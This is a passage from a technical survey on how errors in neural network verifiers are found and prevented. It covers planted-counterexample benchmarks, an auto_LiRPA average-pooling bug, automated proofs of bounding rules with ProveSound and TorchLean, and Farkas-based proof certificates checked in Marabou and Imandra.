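The paper reports these results as percentages, so one false proof out of one looks the same as ten out of ten. Its averages can also mislead, because they ignore how many problems each network has. For the two sigmoid networks, it states that α,β-CROWN with input splitting found counterexamples for an average of 65% of the planted problems. One network has one planted problem and the other has ten, so the counts must be 1 of 1 and 3 of 10, which is 4 of the 11 problems, or 36%.

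Marabou 2023 gave false proofs for 19 of the 20 planted problems on vision transformers, which supports the later judgement of its competition result. Its developers suspect an error in how it interacts with Gurobi's quadratic programming solver, but nobody has identified the exact cause. The 2024 version gave no false proofs on the tanh network and does not support vision transformers.

### The average-pooling error

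The false proofs by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT arose because both tools compute their bounds with the library auto_LiRPA, which handled average-pooling layers incorrectly. These layers replace each small window of values with its average. The kernel size is the width of the window, and the stride is how far the window moves each time. The library treated the two as equal, which would mean that neighbouring windows never overlap. When the two differed, it gave unsound bounds without warning.

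A row of six values between 0 and 1 shows why the assumption matters. Windows of width 3 with a stride of 3 give two averages, whose sum is at most 2. A stride of 1 gives four overlapping windows, whose averages can sum to 4. A verifier that used the coefficients for non-overlapping windows with a stride of 1 would report an upper bound of 2, half the true maximum. This example is simplified and is not the library's actual calculation.

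Zhou and colleagues gave their test cases to the library's developers, who corrected the error. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT have since adopted the corrected version.

Comparing the two tools with each other might never have revealed the bug, because they shared the faulty code. At least one other entry in the 2026 competition, SuperSimple, also used auto_LiRPA. Agreement between verifiers is stronger evidence when they compute their bounds with separately written code.

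The third average-pooling network in the table did not reveal the bug, although it has the same architecture and ten hidden counterexamples. Similarly, in the earlier experiment with deliberate bugs, both tools could shrink every bound by a quarter without returning a false result. Comparing node values with their bounds could have found the pooling error more directly, without a specially trained network, but only on a layer whose stride differed from its kernel size.

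### Problems that are known to be robust

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriStress-GT, a framework that builds networks whose robustness follows from a mathematical argument about their construction. The correct answer is always "proved", so a verifier that reports a violation is wrong.

One construction uses pairs of ReLUs that can't both be inactive. Take z1 = x + 0.1 and z2 = −x + 0.1 for x between −1 and 1. Their sum is always 0.2, so the larger of the two is at least 0.1. The network's score for the correct class is the larger of ReLU(z1) and ReLU(z2), and its score for the other class is 0, so the margin is at least 0.1. But z1 and z2 each range over [−0.9, 1.1], so interval bounds allow both ReLUs to be zero at once and fail to prove robustness.

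Another construction starts the network with a layer that maps every input in the ball to the same point. The network's output is then constant on the ball, however large the rest of the network is. A third uses the difference ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) with b > c, which is never negative because ReLU never decreases.

These problems can reveal loose bounds, slow searches and false counterexamples, but not false proofs, because the properties are true. If an unsound bound makes a verifier report one of them as proved, the verdict is still correct, and the tester will miss the error unless they also check the inner nodes.

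Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 of these problems, with a limit of 600 seconds each:

| Verifier | Proved | "Violated" | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

They attribute many of the wrong "violated" answers to numerical tolerances. In one group of problems, the radius is just below the smallest change that alters the label, for example 99.9% of it. The margin can then fall within a solver's tolerance.

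The labels are less certain for 53 of the problems. For 31 of them, a mixed-integer solver computes the exact radius, and its tolerances could matter when the test radius is 99.99% of the result. The other 22 use polynomial activations. For these, Troxell and colleagues search numerically from 50 random starting points for an input in the ball where the margin is zero. They keep the problem if they find none, but a failed search does not prove robustness. A disagreement on any of the 53 could therefore be due to an error in the label.

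For a separate set of problems, Troxell and colleagues set the radius above the exact limit, so each ball contained a counterexample. One open-source verifier, which they do not name, wrongly reported some of these problems as proved.

The bug affected properties that a network can violate in more than one way, such as robustness against several rival classes. The verifier checked each case with a mixed-integer solver, but it returned only the last result instead of combining the results of all cases. If an earlier rival class could outscore the correct class but the last one could not, the verifier wrongly reported that the property was proved.

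In the small network, an example is the claim that h1 − h2 ≤ 1.5 and y ≤ 3 both hold. The solver first finds that h1 − h2 can exceed 1.5, since it equals 2 at (1, 1), and then that y can't exceed 3. If the verifier keeps only the second result, it reports the whole claim as proved. The corrected version reports a violation as soon as any case has a counterexample, and a proof only if every case is impossible. If it finds no counterexample but can't settle every case, it returns "unknown".

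The error in this verifier was in the code that turned the solver's results into a verdict. A test of the bounds would have missed it, since every node's bounds could have been sound. A developer therefore needs to test both verdicts and node values, because the two tests find different bugs.

### Rewriting and shrinking a test

ReluSplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, makes an existing problem harder without changing the correct answer. It replaces a network with an equivalent one in which some stable ReLUs have become unstable. For instance, if z always lies between 1 and 3, then ReLU(z) is simply z, which also equals

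2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

Both of the new ReLUs are unstable, so the verifier has to relax them or split on them. The 2026 competition included 120 problems based on ReluSplitter, with original problems from four older benchmarks alongside the rewritten ones.

Li and Nguyen aimed to make benchmarks more demanding, but equivalent networks can also test a verifier's soundness. If the verifier proves a property for one version and finds a valid counterexample for the other, and rounding does not explain the difference, the proof is false. The comparison does not detect an error if the verifier gives the same wrong answer for both versions.

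DelBugV, which Raya Elsaleh and Guy Katz presented in 2023, helps developers diagnose a bug but can't discover one, because it needs a failing example. According to Zhou and colleagues, it shrinks the network that triggers the bug to the smallest structure that still produces the wrong result. A developer can then study a few nodes instead of thousands.

### What a passed benchmark shows

A verifier that always answers "unknown" would give no false proofs on SoundnessBench. The absence of false proofs is therefore informative only if the tool can prove comparable properties that are true. On the vision transformers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave no false proofs for the 20 problems with planted counterexamples, but they also proved none of the 20 ordinary problems. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou avoided the average-pooling error but proved none of the 40 ordinary problems on the average-pooling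 networks.

The results for one group of fully connected networks are better evidence. On these networks, α,β-CROWN proved 11 of 20 ordinary problems with activation splitting and 15 with input splitting, and gave no false proofs for the 18 planted ones. Its bounds were evidently tight enough to prove some properties of these networks, so an error in the bounds was more likely to produce a false proof.

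An overall error rate can be misleading even when the tool proves many properties. With activation splitting, α,β-CROWN gave false proofs for 10 of the 206 planted problems, or about 5%, but all ten were among the 20 problems with average pooling. Without those 20 problems, the benchmark would have found no false proofs and missed the bug.

Statistics on passed tests do not transfer easily to new networks. The 206 problems share 26 small, artificial networks with at most 75 inputs, and many come from the same ten or so lines of architecture choices. Passing them gives little evidence about a layer type or a combination of settings that none of those networks uses. A perfect score would put the rate of false proofs below about 1.5% with 95% confidence if the problems were independent random draws from the networks that people verify in practice, but they are not.

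The competition gives broader coverage, but the correct answers are known with less certainty. Vibecheck, a verifier that a team at Stony Brook University built over two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second in 2026. It reported 1,947 proofs in the main track, and the organisers recorded no incorrect result, meaning that no other tool produced a valid counterexample to any of those proofs. The lack of counterexamples is reasonable evidence that most of the claimed results are true, especially where separately written tools reached the same verdict, but it does not establish that Vibecheck's bounding rules are sound.

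Tests are most useful when developers repeat them after every change. Rerunning a saved input that once exposed an error takes a fraction of a second, and the planted counterexamples remain valid even when the verifier changes. But stronger attacks may eventually find these counterexamples, and the verifier would then stop before computing any bounds. Zhou and colleagues recommend retraining the networks against each new attack. Ladner and colleagues suggest more rigorous soundness checks for future competitions, and in the longer term they want tools to supply a checkable proof with every "proved" verdict.

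## Proving the bounding rules correct

Tests find errors only on the networks and inputs that somebody tries. A proof that a bounding rule is sound covers every input set and every network that uses the operation being bounded, and it has to be done only once. Papers that introduce a new verifier usually contain such a proof, written by hand. But Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* that developers often modify an algorithm for speed when they implement it, and the published proof does not cover the modified version. Their tool, ProveSound, proves rules automatically, so a developer can repeat the proof after each change. TorchLean's developers instead write the proofs themselves, and a computer checks every step.

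### What has to be proved for one rule

For each node, an analysis such as DeepPoly stores two numbers l and u and two linear functions L and U of earlier nodes. A rule for an operation is sound if the following holds for every network and every input. Whenever the values of the earlier nodes satisfy their bounds, the value v that the operation computes satisfies the new ones:

l ≤ v ≤ u and L ≤ v ≤ U.

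The weights and the earlier bounds are arbitrary, so the proof may use nothing about them except that the earlier bounds hold.

For the upper line of an unstable ReLU, the claim is that

max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) whenever l < 0 < u and l ≤ z ≤ u.

A number is at least max(0, z) exactly when it is at least 0 and at least z. Multiplying by u − l, which is positive, leaves two inequalities to prove:

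u(z − l) ≥ 0

u(z − l) − z(u − l) = −l(u − z) ≥ 0

The first is the product of u and z − l, and the second is the product of −l and u − z. None of these factors is negative, so neither product is negative, which completes the proof.

An SMT solver, a program that decides logical formulas containing arithmetic, can prove a bounding rule automatically. It searches for numbers l, u and z that satisfy the rule's assumptions but violate its conclusion. If it shows that none exist, the rule is proved. If a developer had forgotten the constant term in the ReLU's upper bounding line and written u·z/(u − l), the solver could return l = −1, u = 1 and z = 1, where the line gives 0.5 but the ReLU is 1.

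### A language for bounding rules

Proving an existing verifier correct line by line would be very hard. The usual libraries, auto_LiRPA among them, are large programs in general-purpose languages, and the mathematics is mixed with memory management and optimisations. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2024), in *ConstraintFlow*, therefore designed a small language in which a developer writes only the mathematics. (The first author, Avaljot Singh, works with Gagandeep Singh, who was the first author of the DeepPoly paper.)

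A ConstraintFlow program first declares what the analysis stores for each node and what those data mean, such as l ≤ v ≤ u. It then gives one rule per operation, written for a single node and the nodes that feed into it. A last line sets the order in which the rules are applied. DeepPoly takes 13 lines, compared with thousands of lines of C in the existing implementation. Its ReLU rule has three cases:

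| Bounds on the input z | New l | New u | New L | New U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l ≥ 0 | l | u | z | z |
| u ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| l < 0 < u | 0 | u | 0 | u(z − l)/(u − l) |

The code printed in both papers tests l > 0 and u < 0 instead of l ≥ 0 and u ≤ 0. A node whose bounds are both 0, such as one with all its weights removed, therefore reaches the third case, where the slope is 0/0. The explanation in the 2025 paper uses the conditions in the table, which avoid this problem.

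### From all networks to one formula

A solver cannot examine every network, because there is no limit on the number of nodes or on how they are connected. Even if the size were fixed at 10,000 nodes, treating every possible connection as an unknown weight would give about 100 million unknowns.

ProveSound uses the fact that a rule looks at only a few nodes at a time. It builds what Singh and colleagues call a symbolic DNN, a fragment of a network that contains just the nodes the rule needs, with an unknown in place of every value, weight and bound. For the ReLU rule, this means one input node z and one output node h. ProveSound then asks the solver whether, in each case of the rule, these assumptions

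- the old bounds hold for z,
- h = max(0, z),
- the condition for the case holds, such as l < 0 < u,
- the new bounds are those the rule computes

always imply that the new bounds hold for h.

Here L and U can each be a single unknown number, because the rule never looks inside them. Other rules do. One example in the paper is a cheaper ReLU rule that, for l ≥ 0, takes the upper function of z and replaces each node in it with that node's own bound. ProveSound then expands U into

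c0 + c1·n1 + c2·n2

where the coefficients are unknown and n1 and n2 are new nodes with unknown bounds of their own. The real formula has more terms, up to a limit the user sets. Which bound replaces n1 depends on the sign of c1, so the formula contains both possibilities.

Suppose the rule ignored the sign and always inserted upper bounds. The solver could choose U = −n1, with n1 = 0 and an upper bound of 1 on n1. Then z = 0 satisfies its old bounds, but the new upper bound is −1, which is below h = 0, so the rule is unsound.

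The fragment makes no assumption about where n1 and n2 are in the network or how they are connected, so it can represent any place where the rule might apply. Singh and colleagues prove that if the solver confirms the formula, the rule preserves soundness in every network within the size limits. The induction over the nodes then extends soundness from single rules to the whole analysis.

The formulas are hard to solve because they multiply unknowns, as in c1·n1. Solvers can in principle decide any such formula over the real numbers, but their worst-case running time is doubly exponential.

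### Loops and calls to other solvers

Back-substitution repeats until only the network's inputs remain. The number of rounds depends on the network, so ProveSound can't write them all out in one formula. The developer instead supplies an invariant, a statement that should hold after every round. For an upper bound on a node v, the invariant is v ≤ e, where e is the current expression.

ProveSound checks that the invariant holds at the start and that one round preserves it for an arbitrary expression e. This is the proof of the sign rule, carried out by a solver. ProveSound then assumes only that the invariant holds for the final expression. The proof therefore doesn't depend on the number of rounds, and a developer may stop the substitution at any layer to save time.

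ProveSound rejects a false invariant because one of the two checks fails. If an invariant is true but too weak, ProveSound may fail to prove a sound rule. For rules without loops or calls to outside solvers, Singh and colleagues prove that the method is complete, meaning it can prove every rule that is sound within the size limits.

Some analyses call a linear programming solver to minimise an expression. ProveSound assumes, without examining the solver, that the number returned is no greater than any value the expression can take. As the section on rounding explained, a floating-point solver can return a number slightly above the true minimum, so this assumption may be false when the analysis runs.

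### Which analyses ProveSound verified

Singh and colleagues applied ProveSound to interval bound propagation, DeepPoly, CROWN, DeepZ, RefineZono, Hybrid Zonotope and Vegas, which also works backwards from the output. They also wrote rules for five activations that they say existing verifiers did not support. Four of these activations are piecewise linear, and the fifth, HardSwish, has a quadratic middle piece. The table shows how many seconds the solver took to prove each new rule.

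| Analysis | ReLU6 | Absolute value | HardSigmoid | HardTanh | HardSwish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hybrid Zonotope | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Vegas | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| DeepZ | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| RefineZono | 2.1 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| DeepPoly and CROWN | 2.5 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

All thirty proofs together took about 47 seconds, so a developer could easily rerun them after every change.

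Two further tests used modified versions of DeepPoly, one that stops back-substitution after two layers and one that stores and reuses earlier results. Singh and colleagues report that ProveSound verified the affine, max-pooling and ReLU rules of both in under three seconds each. The exact times are doubtful because identical figures appear for three of the new activations, which looks like a copying error.

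To test whether ProveSound detects unsound rules, Singh and colleagues used a program to insert random errors into correct rules. For each of the thirty rules in the table, ProveSound found the error in less than 0.9 seconds. This is good evidence that the method can find mistakes, but the mistakes were artificial, so the test doesn't show how often published rules are wrong.

A verified rule can still be needlessly loose. The paper prints a DeepPoly rule for HardSwish, which is 0 below −3, z(z + 3)/6 between −3 and 3, and z above 3. When l is below −3 and u is at least 0, the rule's upper line is the function's value at u multiplied by (z − l). On the interval [−4, 1], this line rises to 10/3 at z = 1, where the function is only 2/3. Dividing by the interval's width, u − l, would give a line that is still sound but a fifth as high. The omission is probably accidental. The rule passed ProveSound's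 check because the line is never below the function.

### Limits of the automatic proofs

ProveSound's proofs hold for any number of layers, but only up to a chosen layer width. For affine rules, the main tests allowed 2,048 inputs per node. A fully connected layer that reads a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs per node, so it needs a proof with a larger limit. Singh and colleagues tested limits of up to 8,192, or more than 64 million weights in one layer. For pooling, the limit was 10 inputs, enough for a 3-by-3 window but not a 4-by-4 one.

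The width limit comes from the solver, which needs a formula of fixed length. The rule has no such limit, and the handwritten proof for weighted sums works for any number of terms.

The omission of sigmoid and tanh is more serious. A developer can write rules for them in ConstraintFlow, but formulas with exponentials may be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle all of them, so Singh and colleagues left these rules out of the verification. A proof would be most useful for these activations, since a tangent placed very slightly wrong makes the bounds unsound. Singh and colleagues suggest solvers that decide such formulas up to a small numerical error as a possible extension.

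### TorchLean: proofs checked in Lean

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs. Its small kernel checks every step of a proof. A theorem can cover layers of any width, but someone has to write the proof.

In TorchLean, George and colleagues define a network as a numbered list of operations, each of which may use only the results of earlier ones. The small network becomes four entries: the input, the affine map to z1 and z2, the ReLU, and the final sum. Computing the entries in order gives the network's output. TorchLean can evaluate the same list with real numbers, 32-bit numbers or intervals. The size of every array is part of its type, so Lean rejects a program that connects layers with mismatched sizes.

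The theorem for interval bounds starts from a list of values vi and a list of boxes Bi, one of each per entry. It assumes that

- every value follows from earlier values by the entry's operation,
- every box follows from earlier boxes by the interval rule for that operation,
- the network's inputs lie in their boxes.

The conclusion is that each vi lies in Bi. The proof is the induction over the nodes described earlier, applied to the numbered list.

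A second theorem states that TorchLean's evaluator and interval program compute values and boxes that satisfy the first two assumptions. So if the network's inputs also lie in their boxes, every computed value lies in its computed box. If a parameter is missing or dimensions don't match, the programs return no result, and the theorem does not cover that entry.

For symbolic bounds, George and colleagues prove that the lines bounding a ReLU are sound for any slope of the lower line from 0 to 1. If TorchLean has no relaxation for an operation, it can use the interval bounds as constant functions, which is sound but looser.

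The paper separates what Lean has proved from what a program checks on each run and what users must trust:

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds for the supported operations | proved |
| Lines around a ReLU | proved |
| Symbolic rules for other operations | proved for some |
| Translation of a TorchLean program into the numbered list | proved for a restricted class of programs |
| 32-bit arithmetic as defined in Lean | proved to match exact arithmetic followed by rounding, if no overflow or invalid value occurs |
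| Bounds supplied by an external verifier | checked on each run |
| Conversion of ONNX files and properties by a Python script | trusted |
| Ordinary floating-point operations, GPU code and hardware | trusted |

A run-time check is weaker than a theorem about all runs because it covers only the result being checked. It also relies on the compiled checker behaving as its source code specifies.

The verified part of TorchLean is so far much weaker than the leading tools. On 30 MNIST problems in the competition's format, TorchLean's interval bounds proved none and its symbolic bounds proved 6, while an external implementation of α-CROWN proved 13. George and colleagues say they are not trying to compete with specialised verifiers and that a full version of α,β-CROWN in Lean is still in progress.

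These runs also used Lean's ordinary 64-bit floating-point numbers for speed. Lean's kernel cannot check operations on those numbers, because code outside Lean's logic performs them. A theorem about exact arithmetic therefore does not fully justify the computed bounds, even though the paper describes the results as verified by Lean.

TorchLean instead defines 32-bit arithmetic inside Lean, specifying every bit. George and colleagues prove that intervals computed with this arithmetic and rounded outward contain the exact results of each supported operation. However, in one experiment on a neural controller, a search step took about 1,212 seconds with this arithmetic, compared with 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python.

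### Verifying the program itself

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025), James Tobler, Hira Taqdees Syeda and Toby Murray verified an executable robustness checker. They wrote the checker in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, so their proof applies to the checker's source code and not just to a mathematical description of it.

Their certifier, like Murray's, relies on a Lipschitz bound L, which limits how fast the margin can change, rather than on bound propagation. The program computes L once per network, and each later certificate needs little more than a comparison of the margin with L·ε. This design leaves much less code to verify than in a tool like α,β-CROWN.

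Earlier implementations of even this simple method had a soundness problem. They computed L from the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector, and estimated that factor by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and approaches the factor from below. For a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, the true factor is 2, but the first estimate from the vector (1, 1) is about 1.58. Stopping early makes L too small and can produce false certificates. Tobler and colleagues proved that their program always computes an upper bound.

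The proof assumes that the network computes with real numbers. Murray's later experiments, described in the section on deployed networks, showed that such guarantees can fail when the network uses floating-point arithmetic.

### What a verified analysis still has to trust

The average-pooling error in auto_LiRPA shows a limit of proving bounding rules correct. Someone could have proved in Lean that the library's calculation was correct for layers whose stride equals the kernel size, but the proof would not have protected users, because the code never checked that the two were equal.

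ProveSound would probably not have caught this error either. A ConstraintFlow rule for average pooling takes a list of input nodes and bounds their average, so the rule can be sound even when the surrounding software supplies the wrong list. To prevent the error, either the software needs to check the stride and report unsupported layers, or the proof has to include the code that selects each window's inputs.

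This problem is likely to recur because rules describe single nodes, whereas fast verifiers process whole layers at once, so someone has to translate the rules into layer operations. The project page of *ConstraintFlow* lists a 2025 paper on a compiler that turns rules for single nodes into operations on whole arrays. Generating the verifier from proved rules removes the manual translation, but users then have to trust the compiler.

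Neither project's proofs cover GPU code. George and colleagues, for instance, prove that their mathematical description of FlashAttention, a fast way of computing the attention layers of language models, equals ordinary attention. In the simplified version they print, the two are equal by definition. They stress that this proof does not cover the GPU program, which they test against the ordinary calculation.

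ProveSound also ignores rounding because its formulas are about real numbers. It would approve the upper line 2(z + 1)/3 for the interval [−1, 2], even though the line with 64-bit coefficients lies slightly below the ReLU at z = 2. TorchLean can state the link between formal and machine arithmetic as an explicit assumption, for example that addition on the target machine gives the same result as addition in the Lean definition. A theorem about the running network then includes this assumption as a condition, so anyone who deploys the network can see what they still have to establish.

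These proofs require some trust in the tools. ProveSound is a Python program that relies on the SMT solver Z3, so a bug in either could make it accept an unsound rule. Its method was proved correct by hand. Lean's theorems depend on a much smaller program, the kernel, but also on the formal definitions. If the definition of a layer differs from what the training software computes, the theorem is about a different network from the one that was trained.

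Differences of this kind can arise when developers convert a trained network to another format. Some export tools record the operations in one sample run, so they can miss a branch that the program takes only for other inputs. The meaning of an operation in an ONNX file also depends on which version of the standard the file declares. A network defined and trained in TorchLean needs no export, though its translation into the numbered list is proved correct only for the restricted class of programs. For a network trained elsewhere, users can compare the outputs of the original and imported versions on many inputs. The comparison catches gross errors such as a wrong padding convention, but it doesn't prove that the two versions always agree.

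## Checking the proof of a single result

A user who can't prove that a verifier is correct can still check each verdict it returns. A "violated" verdict is easy to check by running the counterexample. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025) point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that verifiers currently offer no evidence for a "proved" verdict. A certificate provides that evidence. The verifier outputs it with the verdict, and a separate, much simpler program, called the checker, uses it to confirm the result. If the checker is sound, a bug in the verifier can make it reject a certificate but can't make it accept a false proof.

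A counterexample is never larger than the network's input, but a certificate can be enormous. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, the 2022 paper that added certificates to Marabou, explains that a method that gave a short certificate for every true property would prove that NP equals coNP. Whether they are equal is a major open question in complexity theory.

### A certificate for y ≤ 3

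For the small network, a certificate for y ≤ 3 can consist of three inequalities to add:

h1 ≤ 0.5·z1 + 1

h2 ≤ 0.5·z2 + 1

x1 ≤ 1

Together with the network's equations, the first two inequalities add up to y ≤ x1 + 2, as in backward substitution. The third then gives y ≤ 3. The checker doesn't have to choose slopes or search for anything.

The inequality x1 ≤ 1 is part of the input set. The other two are upper lines for ReLUs, which are guaranteed only if z1 and z2 lie in [−2, 2], so the certificate must also prove these bounds:

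| Bound | Inequalities to add |
|---|---|
| z1 ≤ 2 | x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 |
| z1 ≥ −2 | x1 ≥ −1 and x2 ≥ −1 |
| z2 ≤ 2 | x1 ≤ 1 and −x2 ≤ 1 |
| z2 ≥ −2 | x1 ≥ −1 and −x2 ≥ −1 |

A checker that skipped these four bounds would accept false proofs. If a bug had shrunk the intervals for z1 and z2 to [−0.5, 0.5], as in an earlier example, every addition would be correct, but the resulting bound, y ≤ 1.5, would be false. The checker finds the error only if it requires a proof of z1 ≤ 0.5, which the verifier can't supply because z1 is 2 at (1, 1).

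In a deeper network, the bounds on the second layer depend on the lines for the first layer, so the certificate has to prove the bounds layer by layer. A network with 1,000 unstable ReLUs may need 2,000 such bounds before the checker reaches the output.

### Farkas' lemma

Marabou's certificates are proofs by contradiction. The verifier assumes that a counterexample exists, such as an input with y ≥ 3.1, and combines this assumption with the other inequalities. In this example, those inequalities imply y ≤ 3, so 3.1 ≤ 3, which is impossible.

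Farkas' lemma states that a finite system of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some sum of non-negative multiples of the inequalities gives an impossible inequality, such as 0 ≤ −0.1. A checker needs only the fact that an impossible sum rules out a solution, which is easy to prove because any solution to the system would also satisfy the sum. The converse guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the system has no solution, and a linear programming solver can construct them as it runs.

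Only the multipliers of inequalities must be non-negative. Equations can have multipliers of either sign.

Marabou writes the network as equations with zero on the right and gives each variable a lower and an upper bound. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, describe the resulting check. The certificate contains one multiplier for each equation. The checker multiplies the equations, adds them up and gets a single equation of the form

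c1·v1 + … + cn·vn = 0.

It then computes the largest value the left side can take, using the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative coefficient. If that value is below zero, the equation has no solution within the bounds.

### Case splits and tightened bounds

Farkas' lemma applies only to linear constraints, so Marabou splits ReLUs into cases. For each ReLU with input z and output h, it adds a variable a = h − z, which is never negative. If the ReLU is active, a is 0, and if it is inactive, h is 0. A split therefore only changes bounds, without adding an equation.

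On the small network, this method can prove that y never reaches 2.5, which a single DeepPoly pass could not. The equations are

x1 + x2 − z1 = 0

x1 − x2 − z2 = 0

h1 + h2 − y = 0

h1 − z1 − a1 = 0

h2 − z2 − a2 = 0

and the assumed violation is the bound y ≥ 2.5. Interval propagation gives h1 ≤ 2 and h2 ≤ 2. Three cases are enough:

| Case | New bounds | Combined left side | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
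| z1 ≤ 0 | h1 = 0 | h1 + h2 − y | 0 + 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | a1 = 0, h2 = 0 | h1 + h2 − y | 2 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | a1 = 0, a2 = 0 | 2·x1 + a1 + a2 − y | 2 + 0 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

In the first two cases, only the equation for y has a non-zero multiplier, which is 1. In the last case, the multipliers are 1, 1, 1, −1 and −1, in the order of the equations above.

The certificate is a tree with a split at each branching point and a list of multipliers at each leaf. The checker confirms that every split covers both cases of a ReLU in the network and that every leaf leads to a contradiction. If a leaf fails, the user gets a warning. The property may still be true, because a numerical error in the verifier can also produce a bad leaf.

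The verifier can compute the multipliers in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, because inaccurate multipliers only make the bound looser. If the first multiplier in the last case were 0.999 instead of 1, the terms in x2 and z1 would no longer cancel exactly. The left side would become 1.999·x1 − 0.001·x2 + 0.001·z1 + a1 + a2 − y, whose largest value is −0.498, so the certificate would still be valid.

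With n unstable ReLUs, the tree can have up to 2^n leaves. Marabou reduces the number of splits by tightening bounds, but it must also prove each tightened bound. Isac and colleagues give an example in which h = ReLU(z), h ≤ 5 and z ≤ 7. The verifier can tighten the bound on z to 5, because h equals z when z is positive. Multipliers alone cannot prove this step, since ReLU is not linear. The certificate therefore includes multipliers that prove h ≤ 5 and the ReLU rule used to derive z ≤ 5 from it.

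For the small network, such steps can remove all the splits. If y ≥ 2.5 and h2 ≤ 2, then h1 ≥ 0.5, so the first ReLU must be active and a1 = 0. The same argument gives a2 = 0. The combination from the last row of the table then gives a contradiction for the whole square, so the certificate needs only two tightened bounds and one leaf. The bound h1 ≥ 0.5 is false at (0, 0), but it needs to hold only for counterexamples.

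### A checker that is itself proved correct

Marabou's original checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, and its users have to trust it. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) describes a replacement whose correctness has been proved. Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so the proof applies to the code that runs. Imandra also calculates with exact numbers of any length.

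Desmartin and colleagues prove that if the checker accepts a tree, the equations, bounds and ReLU constraints have no common solution. The proof is by induction over the tree. At a leaf, it uses the easy direction of Farkas' lemma. At a split, they show that any solution must satisfy the bounds of at least one of the two cases, so if neither case has a solution, there was none before the split.

They tested the checker on two small networks, one that predicts collisions between vehicles and one that controls a robot:

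| | Collision network | Robot controller |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs | 137 | 32 |
| Certificates checked | 276 | 180 |
| Average time for Marabou to find the proof | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Average time for the C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Average time for the Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted every certificate. Checking in Imandra took almost five times as long as finding the proof, and roughly 8,000 and 900 times as long as checking in C++. Exact arithmetic accounts for only part of the difference. Desmartin and colleagues also attribute it to Imandra's use of linked lists to store the data, which are slow for equations whose coefficients are mostly zero. The experiment does not separate the two causes.

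Exact arithmetic may take less computation in a Farkas check than in interval propagation. Exact interval propagation multiplies in every layer, so the numbers get longer with depth. In a Farkas check, each term is a product of only three stored numbers (a multiplier, a weight and a bound), and the check needs no division.

These tests covered only certificates smaller than 5 megabytes, which left out 50 of the 506 that Marabou produced. Desmartin and colleagues also switched off bound tightening based on ReLU rules, which is one of Marabou's main ways of avoiding splits.

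The theorem also assumes that the checker is given correct bounds on the hidden nodes, which Marabou computes in advance by interval propagation. If a bug had set the upper bounds of h1 and h2 to 0.5, the checker would accept a proof that y never reaches 1.5, because 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.5 is negative. A complete proof must therefore establish these bounds separately, for example with a verified implementation of the interval rules.

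### Making certificates smaller

Marabou records every tightened bound as soon as it finds one, including many that the final contradiction never uses. Isac and colleagues remove the unused ones. When Marabou closes a leaf, their algorithm checks the coefficients in the final combination. The combination uses a variable's upper bound if its coefficient is positive and its lower bound if the coefficient is negative. If that bound came from a tightening step, the algorithm keeps the step and examines its proof in the same way. It deletes every step it never reaches.

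For instance, Marabou might also have recorded that z1 ≥ 0.5 in the small network's certificate without splits. The algorithm would delete this bound because z1 does not appear in the final combination, 2·x1 + a1 + a2 − y, or in the combinations that prove a1 = 0 and a2 = 0.

Each step has a number that records when the verifier found it, and the algorithm lets a step depend only on earlier ones. Without this rule, two bounds could each be used to prove the other. Isac and colleagues also give two procedures that, for each step, look for a smaller set of bounds that is still sufficient, which makes more of the remaining steps unnecessary.

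Across several benchmarks, their best version made certificates 37% to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. It added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. The savings are worthwhile, but they don't change the worst case, because the certificate must still contain a contradiction for every leaf of the tree.

Another approach is to prove the property for a smaller network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes certificates with two parts. One proves the property for the smaller network, and the other proves that the smaller network allows every output of the original. The paper uses the verifier CORA to build the smaller network and Marabou to prove the property.

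CORA removes groups of neurons with similar bounds and replaces their contribution to the next layer with an interval. If it removed h2 from the small network, the output would become h1 plus any number in [0, 2], with a maximum of 4. This is enough to prove y ≤ 4.5 but not y ≤ 3, because the reduced network allows an output of 4 at (1, 1), where the original gives 2. When the verifier finds such a false counterexample, it restores some of the detail and tries again. The second part of the certificate has to prove that h2 lies in [0, 2], so it too depends on sound bounds for inner nodes.

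Elboher and colleagues describe this as work in progress. They expect smaller certificates because the networks are smaller, but they have not yet implemented or evaluated the approach.

### Certificates from GPU verifiers
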